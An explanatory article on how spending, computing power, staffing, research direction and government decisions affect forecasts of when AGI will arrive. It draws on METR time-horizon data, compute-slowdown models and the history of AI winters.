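# How decisions by researchers, funders and governments affect forecasts of when AGI will arrive

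## What an AGI timeline is and why it depends on decisions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. An AGI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach that level or pass some narrower milestone on the way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, found that within five years expert estimates had shifted from the middle of the century towards the near term.

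AI improves because people buy chips, hire researchers, choose problems to work on and permit data centres, and any of them could decide differently. Some of them adjust their plans in response to AI progress, and others in response to forecasts. So every timeline contains assumptions about what people will decide, though forecasters often leave them unstated.

### Dates as probability distributions

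A timeline forecast is a probability distribution, which gives a probability for each date on which AGI might arrive. In conversation, people reduce it to one number, as in "I have a two-year timeline", and that number is ambiguous. They may mean the average arrival date across only those futures in which AGI arrives, but more often they mean the median, the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* explains that the average across all futures is undefined if there is any chance that AGI never arrives.

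The mode, or single most likely year, can also confuse readers. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, and many readers took the title for a prediction. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

The two can differ because timeline distributions usually have a long tail to the right. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, examines a forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo, the first author of *AI 2027*, held in early 2026 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The distribution peaked in 2028 but gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval, which leaves a tenth of the probability on either side, ran from 2027 to some point after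 2050. Ord also divided the forecast by American presidential terms, with 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. A minister who heard only "four years" would probably plan for three to five, which leaves out most of the forecast's range.

Comparing single numbers can also exaggerate disagreement. In November 2026 Kokotajlo, who expected superintelligence in 2027, debated the researcher Ege Erdil, whose median for full automation is 2040. Both estimated the chance that an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil put it at around 20% and Kokotajlo above 50%, and that both agreed this was not a huge difference.

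### AGI and the milestones around it

A distribution also has to be about a specific event, and people use "AGI" to mean several. The definition at the start of this section is close to those used by Sarma and colleagues and in OpenAI's founding charter. Stricter definitions require AI to beat people at every task. Some looser ones are arguably met already. Ord mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* arguing that the best AI at the time should count as AGI.

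The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. In a large 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for full automation of all human occupations becoming possible. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of such gaps to people confusing three stages. First, the capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Later, people build it into products and workflows. Later still, it affects productivity, labour markets or the balance of power between states. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right. Different people's decisions also matter at each stage. For example, a regulator or a cautious customer can delay deployment without delaying the capability.

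The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, has mostly stopped using the word AGI because of these ambiguities. It instead forecasts narrower milestones, three of which are relevant here.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an **automated coder (AC)** roughly as AI for which a leading AI company would sooner give up its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's forecasting model, described in *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025), uses a more precise test: with 5% of a present-day company's computing power, the AIs alone must be as productive at coding as the company's human coders would be without any AI. An AC therefore does not have to outperform human engineers who have AI tools.

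A **superhuman AI researcher (SAR)** fully automates AI research at the level of the best humans. This requires coding ability and what the forecasters call research taste, which is skill at setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. To count as a SAR in the model, an AI must first qualify as an AC. Then, using 1% of the company's computing power, it must show research taste as good as that of a research staff whose members are all as skilled as the top researcher.

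A **top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI)** equals or surpasses the leading human specialists in nearly every kind of cognitive work. In the model's test, the system is placed in today's world with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It must then be able to automate 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States, though it need only handle any tenth of them at once, using half the country's AI computing power. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), "AGI" in the group's charts means TED-AI. That is a higher bar than "most economically valuable work".

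AC and SAR both describe AI that does the work of building AI, so reaching either would change how fast later milestones come.

### Eclipses and bridges

Astronomers expect a total solar eclipse on 2 August 2027, and neither their forecast nor anyone's decisions can change the date. A bridge's opening date, however, depends on decisions. An engineer can estimate it from the number of spans built so far and the rate of construction, but the estimate holds only while the money and the crews keep coming. The date could move forward if a council votes for a night shift, or back if a court halts the work.

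Economists call a quantity *endogenous* if the system under study determines it, and *exogenous* if something outside the system does. The bridge's budget is exogenous in the engineer's calculation, which takes it as given. In a wider account that includes the council, the budget is endogenous, because the council may vote more money once it sees that the bridge is nearly finished, or after reading an estimate that the bridge won't be finished by the next election.

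The arrival date of AGI, like the completion date of a bridge, depends on people's decisions, but AGI is harder to forecast because nobody has a design for the finished system. Some prediction is still possible, as people forecast bridges tolerably well when the funding is committed and the council is stable. However, two forecasters who agree about every technical fact can still disagree about when AGI will arrive because they expect different decisions.

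### Effective compute and the general form

To describe how decisions lead to progress, forecasters need a way to measure it. Many use *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Suppose a company trains a new model with ten times the computing power of its last one, using new methods that need only a third as much computing power to reach the same ability. The new model has thirty times the effective compute of the last one.

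A weakness of this measure is that "the same ability" means nothing until someone picks a test of ability. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges this and adds that it is increasingly doubtful whether a single figure for training compute can determine what a model can do. Effective compute is still useful here because it shows where decisions enter, since money buys the computing power while researchers and their experiments produce the efficiency. Several forecasting models calculate efficiency from research effort with a *semi-endogenous growth model*, borrowed from economics, in which each gain takes more effort than the last. Growth therefore fades unless inputs keep increasing.

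The general form takes two lines:

pace of progress = *f*(inputs)

inputs = *g*(progress so far, forecasts, everything else)

The inputs are money, computing power and research labour, and their course over time is the *input path*. The function *f* is a property of the technology and gives the progress that a certain amount of input produces. The function *g* is people's *reaction function*, the rule by which their decisions depend on AI progress or on forecasts of it. "Everything else" covers their values, their rivals, interest rates and the law. AGI arrives when accumulated progress crosses some threshold.

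As a hypothetical example, suppose AGI needed a thousand times today's effective compute. If effective compute grew tenfold each year, AGI would arrive in three years. If funders lost patience and growth fell to about threefold a year, it would take a little over six years, even though the facts about the technology were the same.

Many forecasts assume a path for inputs such as investment. Sarma and colleagues say their analysis "largely assumes that the current trajectory of investment, scaling, and improvement will persist". They list five things that could break this assumption: a technical plateau, shortages of computing power, tighter credit, a public backlash and regulation. At least the last three would result from people changing their minds.

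### Three kinds of dependence

"The date depends on what people do" can mean three different things, and writers on timelines often run them together.

**The date depends on inputs that people choose.** This is true of any engineering project. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effect of one such choice on AI. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, had proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next ones. Lifland added a rule like this to the AI Futures Model, starting in January 2027 and applying to every increment of improvement. The median arrival of SAR became about two months later, and that of TED-AI three and a half to five months later. These model estimates are highly uncertain, and they are on the high side because Lifland applied the rule so strictly.

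**Progress affects those choices.** As AI gets better at research, companies give it more research to do, which increases their research labour without new hires. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved its forecasts sharply earlier, mainly because of this estimate. Responses to progress can also slow it, for instance when an alarming new ability leads a government to step in.

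**Forecasts influence those choices.** People act on progress they expect. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Their stated reason is that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. This is a request rather than a decision. Forecasts can also encourage faster development. Sarma and colleagues observe that influential timeline models increasingly shape investment in AI. The effect of a published forecast on the event it predicts is called *reflexivity*, which is absent in the case of the eclipse.

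Responses to progress and responses to forecasts are the hardest to tell apart, because forecasters revise their dates whenever a striking new model appears. One way to distinguish them is to ask whether the decision would have been the same if nobody had made a prediction. An investor who puts in more money because last year's models sold well is reacting to progress, while one who puts in more despite poor sales, because they expect AGI in 2029, is reacting to a forecast. The distinction matters for prediction because a mistaken forecast can change spending even when nothing about AI has changed.

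### Who decides

Researchers choose what they work on, which methods they try and how much of the work they delegate to AI. Company leaders divide computing power among training new models, running experiments and serving customers, and they decide when a training run starts and whether the company may use a new model internally. Investors determine how much computing power companies have, while public and philanthropic funders support research that the market might not. Governments can restrict chip exports, block a model's release, fund their own research or negotiate with other governments.

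None of these groups sets the date alone. A timeline usually asks when AGI will first exist anywhere, so if the leading company stops while its rivals carry on, the date moves by roughly the length of its lead at most. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) reports a related point from Anthropic, that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without achieving much else. Larger shifts would require several decision-makers to act together. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Larsen, one of the forecasters behind a proposal of that kind, who wants the development of superintelligence spread over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", under a deal between the major powers. Under such a plan, governments and companies would choose the date.

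A forecast also doesn't determine what its readers do. Sarma and colleagues note that an official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast may reach different conclusions because they weigh security against innovation differently. A reaction function therefore has to describe specific people and their aims, which is a large part of why forecasters so often leave it out.

### Two kinds of forecast

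Forecasters handle a possible decision to slow down in two main ways. A *no-slowdown forecast* assumes that nobody deliberately and substantially slows AI development. An *all-things-considered forecast* also accounts for the chance of slowdowns and other changes of direction.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasters admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they had not been clear about whether their forecasts allowed for slowdowns. Their supporting documents implied that they did, but some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed there would be none. They decided to forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. In November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that SAR would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown".

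The same group uses "all-things-considered" more narrowly, to mean a forecaster's view after correcting the model's output for its likely flaws. In December 2025 Eli Lifland moved a median from late 2030 to mid-2032 in this way, mostly to allow for unknown errors in the model and shortages of training data. Such a forecast can still assume that nobody slows AI development.

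## How money, computing power and staff set the date

To estimate how much sooner AGI would arrive if companies spent more, a forecaster needs a measure of AI progress and a formula connecting it to spending. One widely used measure, from METR, is the length of the tasks that AI can complete. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) provides a formula, which implies that if the computing power used for research grows half as fast, task length will also grow half as fast. This formula is one possible version of the function *f*, which turns inputs into progress.

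### The time-horizon trend

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50% succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours. The human time indicates how difficult the task is, and the AI usually finishes sooner.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, based the measure on 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning. One of the shortest takes three seconds and consists of picking out the shell script from four files. A much longer one takes eight hours and involves making a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock, and AI models then attempted each task about eight times. For each model,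 the researchers fitted a curve:

probability of success = σ(*k* × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability. The fit gives each model a value for *k*, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and a value for *h*, the 50% horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithms cancel and the probability of success is 50%.

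The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, to 110 minutes for the company's o3 model in 2025. It doubled about every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Horizons at an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter but grew at nearly the same pace. By extending the trend at a 50% success rate, Kwa and colleagues predicted that the horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

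More recent growth has been faster than the long-run average. For METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the organisation re-tested 14 models on a revised set of 228 tasks, including 31 that take a person eight hours or more. The doubling time now depends heavily on where the trend line starts:

| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
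| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The columns differ partly because the revised task set lowered the scores of older models and raised those of newer ones. The growth rate is still better established than any single model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, re-ran the analysis to account for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

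The best models have also become hard to measure, because they can complete nearly everything in the test. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster now at METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March METR had estimated 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that the January forecast had been much too conservative. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours on the revised tasks are unreliable.

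METR added much longer tasks in November 2026 with its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

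A working week on these tasks is easier than a working week in most jobs, because the tasks are self-contained, a computer can score most of them, and the human completion times come from people new to the project. AI does worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

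*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizon estimates with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The comparison uses horizons inferred from a general capability score, so some of the gap may come from that conversion. Even so, anyone who turns a horizon trend into an AGI date has to decide how long a horizon, and on what kind of work, would count as AGI. The formula below predicts only how spending affects the horizon.

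### From computing power to task length

Whitfill and colleagues start with two equations. The first is:

*Y* = *F*(*AC*)

*Y* is the 50% time horizon in minutes. *C* is the computing power used to train a model, and *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms, so *AC* is effective compute. *F* converts effective compute into a time horizon, and at this stage it can be any smooth function.

The second equation comes from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones of how research produces ideas:

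d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) · *E*^λ

The left-hand side is the speed at which algorithms improve, and ∝ means "is proportional to". *E* is the computing power that researchers use for experiments. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra experiments help. If λ is 1, doubling *E* doubles the speed of improvement, and if λ is lower, the gain is smaller. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

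Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, meaning its improvement per year relative to its current level:

growth of *A* ∝ *E*^λ / *A*^β

As algorithms improve, the bottom of the fraction gets larger and growth slows, unless companies keep increasing *E*. Growth is steady only when the top and bottom grow at the same rate, which happens when λ × growth of *E* equals β × growth of *A*. Rearranging gives:

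growth of *A* = (λ/β) × growth of *E*

When the growth of *E* changes, algorithmic progress takes time to reach its new steady rate, but Whitfill and colleagues calculate that half the adjustment happens within months.

Next, they find how the horizon responds. Suppose that a 1% increase in effective compute lengthens the horizon by γ% (gamma). Because effective compute is *A* multiplied by *C*, its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates:

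growth of *Y* = γ × (growth of *C* + growth of *A*)

The authors then assume that training and experiments each take a constant share of a company's research compute, which is *C* and *E* added together. Everything on the right-hand side then depends on a single growth rate:

growth of *Y* = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

For the horizon's growth rate to stay proportional to that of compute, γ must stay the same as models improve. The paper argues that it does, because horizons and computing power both grew at roughly constant rates between 2019 and 2025. If the equation is right, that could only happen with a constant γ. The paper estimates γ at 0.454, so ten times as much effective compute makes the horizon a little under three times as long.

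Two steady trends are not enough to establish that one causes the other, since OpenAI's staff also grew steadily over much of this period. The causal claim comes from the two starting equations, so the forecast is only as reliable as those equations.

### A worked example

Suppose AI needs a horizon ten times longer than today's to reach some milestone. That is about 3.3 doublings, which would take about 23 months at seven months per doubling. If the growth rate of research compute halves, the doubling time becomes 14 months, and the milestone is about 47 months away.

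A company can halve the growth rate of its computing power and still buy more each year. If it used to quadruple its computing power every year, it would only have to slow to doubling it, which would still delay the milestone by two years.

A one-time increase in spending moves the date less than a lasting change in how fast spending grows. OpenAI's research compute and its models' horizons grew at almost the same rate, so in this forecasting model a permanent doubling of compute eventually doubles the horizon. If horizons double every seven months, the extra compute brings later milestones forward by about seven months. To move a date by several years, funders would have to keep compute growing faster or slower for a long time.

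### Testing the formula on two model families

To check whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models that use the same algorithms but differ in size, within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. If the theory holds, a graph of horizon against training compute, both on logarithmic scales, should be a straight line with the same slope for each family.

Most of the horizons were inferred from scores on standard benchmarks. The Llama models were also tested on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does. Across 30 data points, a single slope accounted for about 91% of the variation in horizon that remained after each combination of model family and benchmark was given its own starting level (R² = 0.906).

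The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained all three sizes of Llama on the same text, which gave the larger models less data relative to their size. That ratio probably varied less among the models METR tested. Correcting for this raised R² to 0.949.

The fit held while training compute varied by a factor of about 10,000, but the authors do not consider evidence from two families decisive. Their test also covers only the first equation. Because algorithms are the same within each family, the test cannot show whether experimental compute drives algorithmic progress, which is the more doubtful assumption. They estimate algorithmic progress at a factor of about 3.5 a year, with a wide 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 37.

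### A forecast from OpenAI's spending plans

Whitfill and colleagues then applied the formula to OpenAI's research compute. They estimated this compute for 2018 to 2025 from the company's tax filings and data from the research group Epoch AI. For later years they used the company's spending projection, which The Information had reported in September 2025, and assumed that the computing power each dollar buys would keep growing at its historical rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

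If compute had kept growing on its old trend, AI would have reached a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2029. Under OpenAI's compute projection, it would do so in 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay relative to the old trend is seven years.

The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. A task length that AI can reach by 2027 is hardly affected, but if one is still several doublings away in 2028, all of those doublings happen at the slower rate. Delays are also longer at 80% reliability, because the tasks AI can complete that reliably are shorter to begin with.

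The results are sensitive to whether γ stays constant. In an appendix, a version of the model in which γ falls as compute increases fits the Llama and Qwen data slightly better. In that version, the slowdown delays a one-week horizon by seven years, compared with two years in the main forecast.

The scenario is presented as mainly illustrative. The spending path was one company's plan at the time, and companies can revise such plans when their revenue or investors' expectations change.

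### What happened in 2026

Horizons grew much faster than the forecast assumed. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 40 hours, it would have to double just over twice to reach 167 hours. That would take about seven months at the recent pace, which points to mid-2027, or a little over 14 months at the old seven-month doubling time, which points to around the start of 2028. Either way, AI would pass the milestone before a slowdown beginning in 2028 could delay it much, so the 2033 date now looks far too late.

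Horizon growth could still be proportional to compute growth. But under that formula, a doubling time of 3.6 months would require research compute to grow about twice as fast as it did between 2019 and 2025, and OpenAI projected that it would grow at roughly the old rate. Unless actual spending rose far above that projection, something else must have contributed to the faster doubling.

One possibility is that companies changed how they used their computing power. The formula assumes that training and experiments each get a constant share, and it has no separate term for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Moving computing power to a more productive use can speed up progress, but the effect fades once most of the shift is complete.

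There may also be a delay between buying computing power and using it well. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the error of OpenAI's models in predicting text had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. A forum comment in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and that once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of research and its unused computing capacity in quick succession. The commenter considers this the leading explanation but does not claim to be certain. If gw is right, spending over those two years affected the date, but its effect on progress came much later than a smooth formula would suggest.

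A third explanation is that AI itself is speeding up research, as METR found at Anthropic, and the formula leaves this out.

### Staff and the limits of a compute-only model

The second equation has no term for people. This would be reasonable if researchers had more ideas than they could test, so that only additional experiments could speed them up. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues relax the assumption by replacing *E* with a combination of computing power and labour:

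research input = *E*^(1−α) · *L*^α

*L* is the number of researchers, and α (alpha) is the weight of labour relative to computing power. An earlier estimate for OpenAI put α at about 0.67, which gives labour twice the weight of experimental compute. OpenAI's staff had been growing by a factor of about 1.6 a year. With these figures, if computing power grew half as fast and hiring continued as before, horizon growth would fall by about 45%, compared with 50% in the simpler model. In the worked example, the milestone would be about 42 months away, compared with 47 in the simpler model.

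These numbers also show roughly how much hiring contributes. If halving compute growth removes 45% of horizon growth, then compute growth accounts for about 90% of horizon growth and staff growth for about 10%. A complete hiring freeze would therefore lengthen a seven-month doubling time to just under eight months. The effect is small because staff numbers grow much more slowly than computing power. Researchers still matter, since the estimate gives them most of the weight in algorithmic research. The formula also treats them as identical, so it cannot show what happens when a company loses its best people or moves them to a different problem.

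The result changes if *L* can grow much faster. A company cannot hire ten times as many skilled researchers in a year, but if AI can do their work, the company could add that much research labour by running more copies of the AI. Better AI would then produce better algorithms, which would produce still better AI, so progress could accelerate even if growth in computing power did not. The extreme case is a *software-only singularity*, a runaway improvement in algorithms that needs no additional chips.

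The authors assume that no feedback loop from AI automating research has begun. They say their model is accurate only until one begins, or while computing power is the main constraint on research. Forecasters who expect AI to automate research soon can therefore accept the whole derivation and still reject the resulting dates. They disagree with the authors about whether more research labour would help much without more computing power for experiments.

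### Power, chips and data

Funders can choose how much to spend, but physical limits determine how much computing power the money can buy. In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 a company could probably train a model using about 2 × 10^29 arithmetic operations, roughly 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. They expected electrical power to be the tightest limit, followed by chip manufacturing and then the supply of training data. All these estimates had wide ranges.

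If training compute quadrupled every year from 2023, it would be about 16,000 times higher by 2030. On these estimates, companies could stay close to the historical trend until near the end of the decade. In OpenAI's 2025 projection, however, growth in compute slows from around 2028. This suggests that budgets could slow growth before physical limits do, although the comparison is loose because the estimates are for the largest single training run and OpenAI's projection is for its total research compute.

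Construction times limit how quickly funders can add computing power. Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that the growth of computing power would slow because larger projects have longer lead times. Power stations and chip factories take years to build, so the computing power available in 2028 depends largely on orders that companies place well before then. A sudden increase in investment might raise prices at first and add much computing power only later. Forecasters can therefore predict computing power for the next year or two more easily than for the 2030s.

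Data is harder to fit into the formula. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of each year's published methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times more efficient. The experiments used at most 10^19 operations, very little by current standards, so the results may differ for the largest models.

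If the result carries over, much of what the formula counts as algorithmic progress comes from collecting and filtering text, which takes money and staff as well as experiments. Companies that paid for better data could make *A* grow faster without more computing power. If good data became scarce, *A* would grow more slowly even if spending on chips continued on its current trend.

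## How researchers' choice of direction moves the date

Two companies with the same budget, chips and staff can progress at very different rates if their researchers work on different problems. Running more experiments may steadily produce better algorithms when researchers are improving existing methods, but it is less clear that this works when the next step requires a new idea.

### An argument from missing ideas

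In 2023 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who researches AI alignment, argued that the date of AGI depends partly on how many people look for such ideas. The argument has four steps:

1. People will first build AGI by combining a set of significant ideas about intelligence, and some of those ideas may not exist yet.
2. How soon the missing ideas arrive depends on how many people are looking for them.
3. That number depends on careers, funding and fashion.
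4. A forecast of the date therefore contains a forecast of what researchers will choose to do.

Benson-Tilsen admitted to having no idea how many people would be doing original research relevant to AGI in 15 years, and forecast a 3% to 10% chance of AGI within about 10 to 15 years, with a median around 2075. The forecast defined AGI as AI that can work out new things and use them to change the world, as humanity does. This is stricter than defining it as AI that can do "most economically valuable work".

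The first step is the most disputed, and Benson-Tilsen holds it only weakly. Critics replied that evolution produced intelligence without understanding it, so researchers might also succeed by tinkering with the parts they have. The argument still applies if the first step is uncertain. A forecaster who thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI needs new ideas should let 30% of the forecast depend on how hard people look for them.

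Doubling the number of researchers probably doesn't halve the wait for AGI, because many newcomers vary the same existing methods and some insights have to come before others. Benson-Tilsen used this point against the researcher Carl Shulman's argument that AGI is unusually likely in any given year now because companies are increasing computing power so quickly. Benson-Tilsen replied that the argument works only if every necessary input is growing quickly, and that original thinking about intelligence is not.

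Benson-Tilsen suggested modelling the wait for AGI with Erlang distributions, which describe how long it takes for a fixed number of random events to happen one after another. Suppose AGI needs five more ideas, and 100 researchers take four years on average to find each one. The average wait is 20 years, but the standard deviation is 20/√5, or about nine years, so even someone who knew how many ideas were missing could not name a precise date.

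With 200 researchers, the average wait falls to 10 years if progress is proportional to their number, or to about 14 if doubling the researchers makes progress only 1.4 times as fast. In the proportional case, AGI arrives about five years later if a change of fashion halves the original group for a decade, and ten years later if everyone leaves for that decade. A period of neglect can't delay AGI by more than its own length unless the field also loses knowledge or trained people.

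### AI winters

Periods when funding and interest in AI collapsed are known as *AI winters*, and they offer some evidence of how much neglect matters.

The earliest case concerns neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting the connections between simple units. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced one of the first, the perceptron, in 1958. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks with a single trainable layer cannot compute some simple functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Networks with more layers can, but no method for training them was widely known, and Minsky and Papert guessed that studying them would lead nowhere. Funders and students increasingly chose symbolic AI, in which programmers write down facts and rules. For more than a decade, only a minority of AI researchers worked on neural networks.

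The Science Research Council, which funded most academic AI research in Britain, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review the field. In his 1973 report, Lighthill concluded that AI had fallen far short of what researchers had promised, and that methods which worked on toy problems failed on larger ones because the number of possibilities to search grew too fast. The council then withdrew much of its support, and AI research continued at only a few universities. Large-scale public funding returned in 1983 with the Alvey programme, Britain's response to a Japanese project to build a new generation of computers.

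A decade of low funding in one country delayed worldwide progress by less than a decade, because researchers could move. Geoffrey Hinton finished a doctorate on neural networks at Edinburgh in the 1970s, struggled to find funding in Britain and left for California. Hinton worked there with David Rumelhart, and in 1986 they and Ronald Williams published the paper that popularised backpropagation, a way to train networks with several layers. Most of the British cuts also fell on symbolic AI and robotics, which were not the main route to today's systems.

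Whether an AI winter delays AGI depends on which research loses its funding. The downturn of the late 1980s again hit symbolic AI. In 1987 the market for Lisp machines, specialised computers for running symbolic programs, collapsed as cheaper general-purpose workstations caught up. Companies selling expert systems, which imitate specialists by following hand-written rules, shrank or closed. DARPA, the US military's research agency, cut AI spending in the programme it had begun in 1983. Neural networks were gaining followers at the time, so the cuts may have pushed some researchers towards the approach that later succeeded.

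In the 1990s, neural networks again lost favour to simpler statistical methods. They became central to the field again in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton used one to win an image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up.

### The hardware lottery

Researchers in 1969 lacked suitable computers, so neglect alone doesn't explain the 43 years between *Perceptrons* and that contest. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that a research idea often wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals.

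Neural networks are Hooker's main example. Researchers first described backpropagation in 1963. By 1989 they had combined it with networks for recognising images, but the field did not widely accept deep networks until the 2010s. Training them mostly involves multiplying large grids of numbers. Standard processors at the time had to move all that data through a narrow channel to memory, which made networks with many layers impractical. Graphics processors (GPUs), which companies developed for video games and animation, happened to be good at this arithmetic. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another team did the same job with two processor cores and four GPUs.

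Software also influenced researchers' choice of direction. Lisp and Prolog, which AI students had to learn until the mid-1990s, suited logical rules well but were awkward for neural networks.

If hardware was the main obstacle, more neural network researchers in 1975 would have made little difference. Some researchers were running neural networks on GPUs by 2004, eight years before the contest, so neglect alone may have delayed progress by less than a decade. But hardware also depends on decisions. Hooker describes several attempts to build chips for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, which failed because development was expensive, teams did not share software and there was no consumer market. Patient funders might have kept one of these projects going, in which case neglect caused a longer delay.

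Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. The historical record is also biased towards ideas that eventually worked. Researchers remember neural networks as wrongly neglected because they succeeded, but many other abandoned ideas would probably have failed however much money they received. An estimate based on neural networks alone will therefore probably overstate the harm done by neglect.

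Hooker expects the lottery to continue because chipmakers now design for the neural networks that companies already use. Developing a new chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years, and the investment paid off only if the chip was used for more than three years. One idea that fitted GPUs poorly was the capsule network, an alternative design for image recognition that ran very slowly on them but reasonably well on ordinary processors. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) points out that specialisation also speeds progress by concentrating effort on ideas that researchers can test immediately. How specialisation affects the date of AGI therefore depends on whether the favoured approach can produce it.

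Researchers can also influence hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, which would give manufacturers a reason to build them.

### The dispute over language models

The same worry now applies to large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text. In June 2024 François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC puzzles described below, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that OpenAI had probably set back AGI by five to ten years. He argued that other leading companies stopped publishing their methods after OpenAI did, and that OpenAI's success drew nearly everyone into language models, which he thinks lead away from AGI. He added that AI had progressed faster around 2015, with perhaps a thousandth as many people, because they explored more directions.

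Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, makes a related criticism. Brown University (2026) reports that he dismissed the idea that language models will reach human-level intelligence as "complete BS". He favours *world models*, systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict the results of actions. According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, Mark Zuckerberg supported his project at Meta, but in 2025 the company's AI organisation switched to catching up on language models, and LeCun left.

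These criticisms claim both that language models cannot become AGI without something else and that concentrating on them delays AGI. The first claim could be true and the second false if language models make the missing parts easier to find, or if they bring in money to fund the search.

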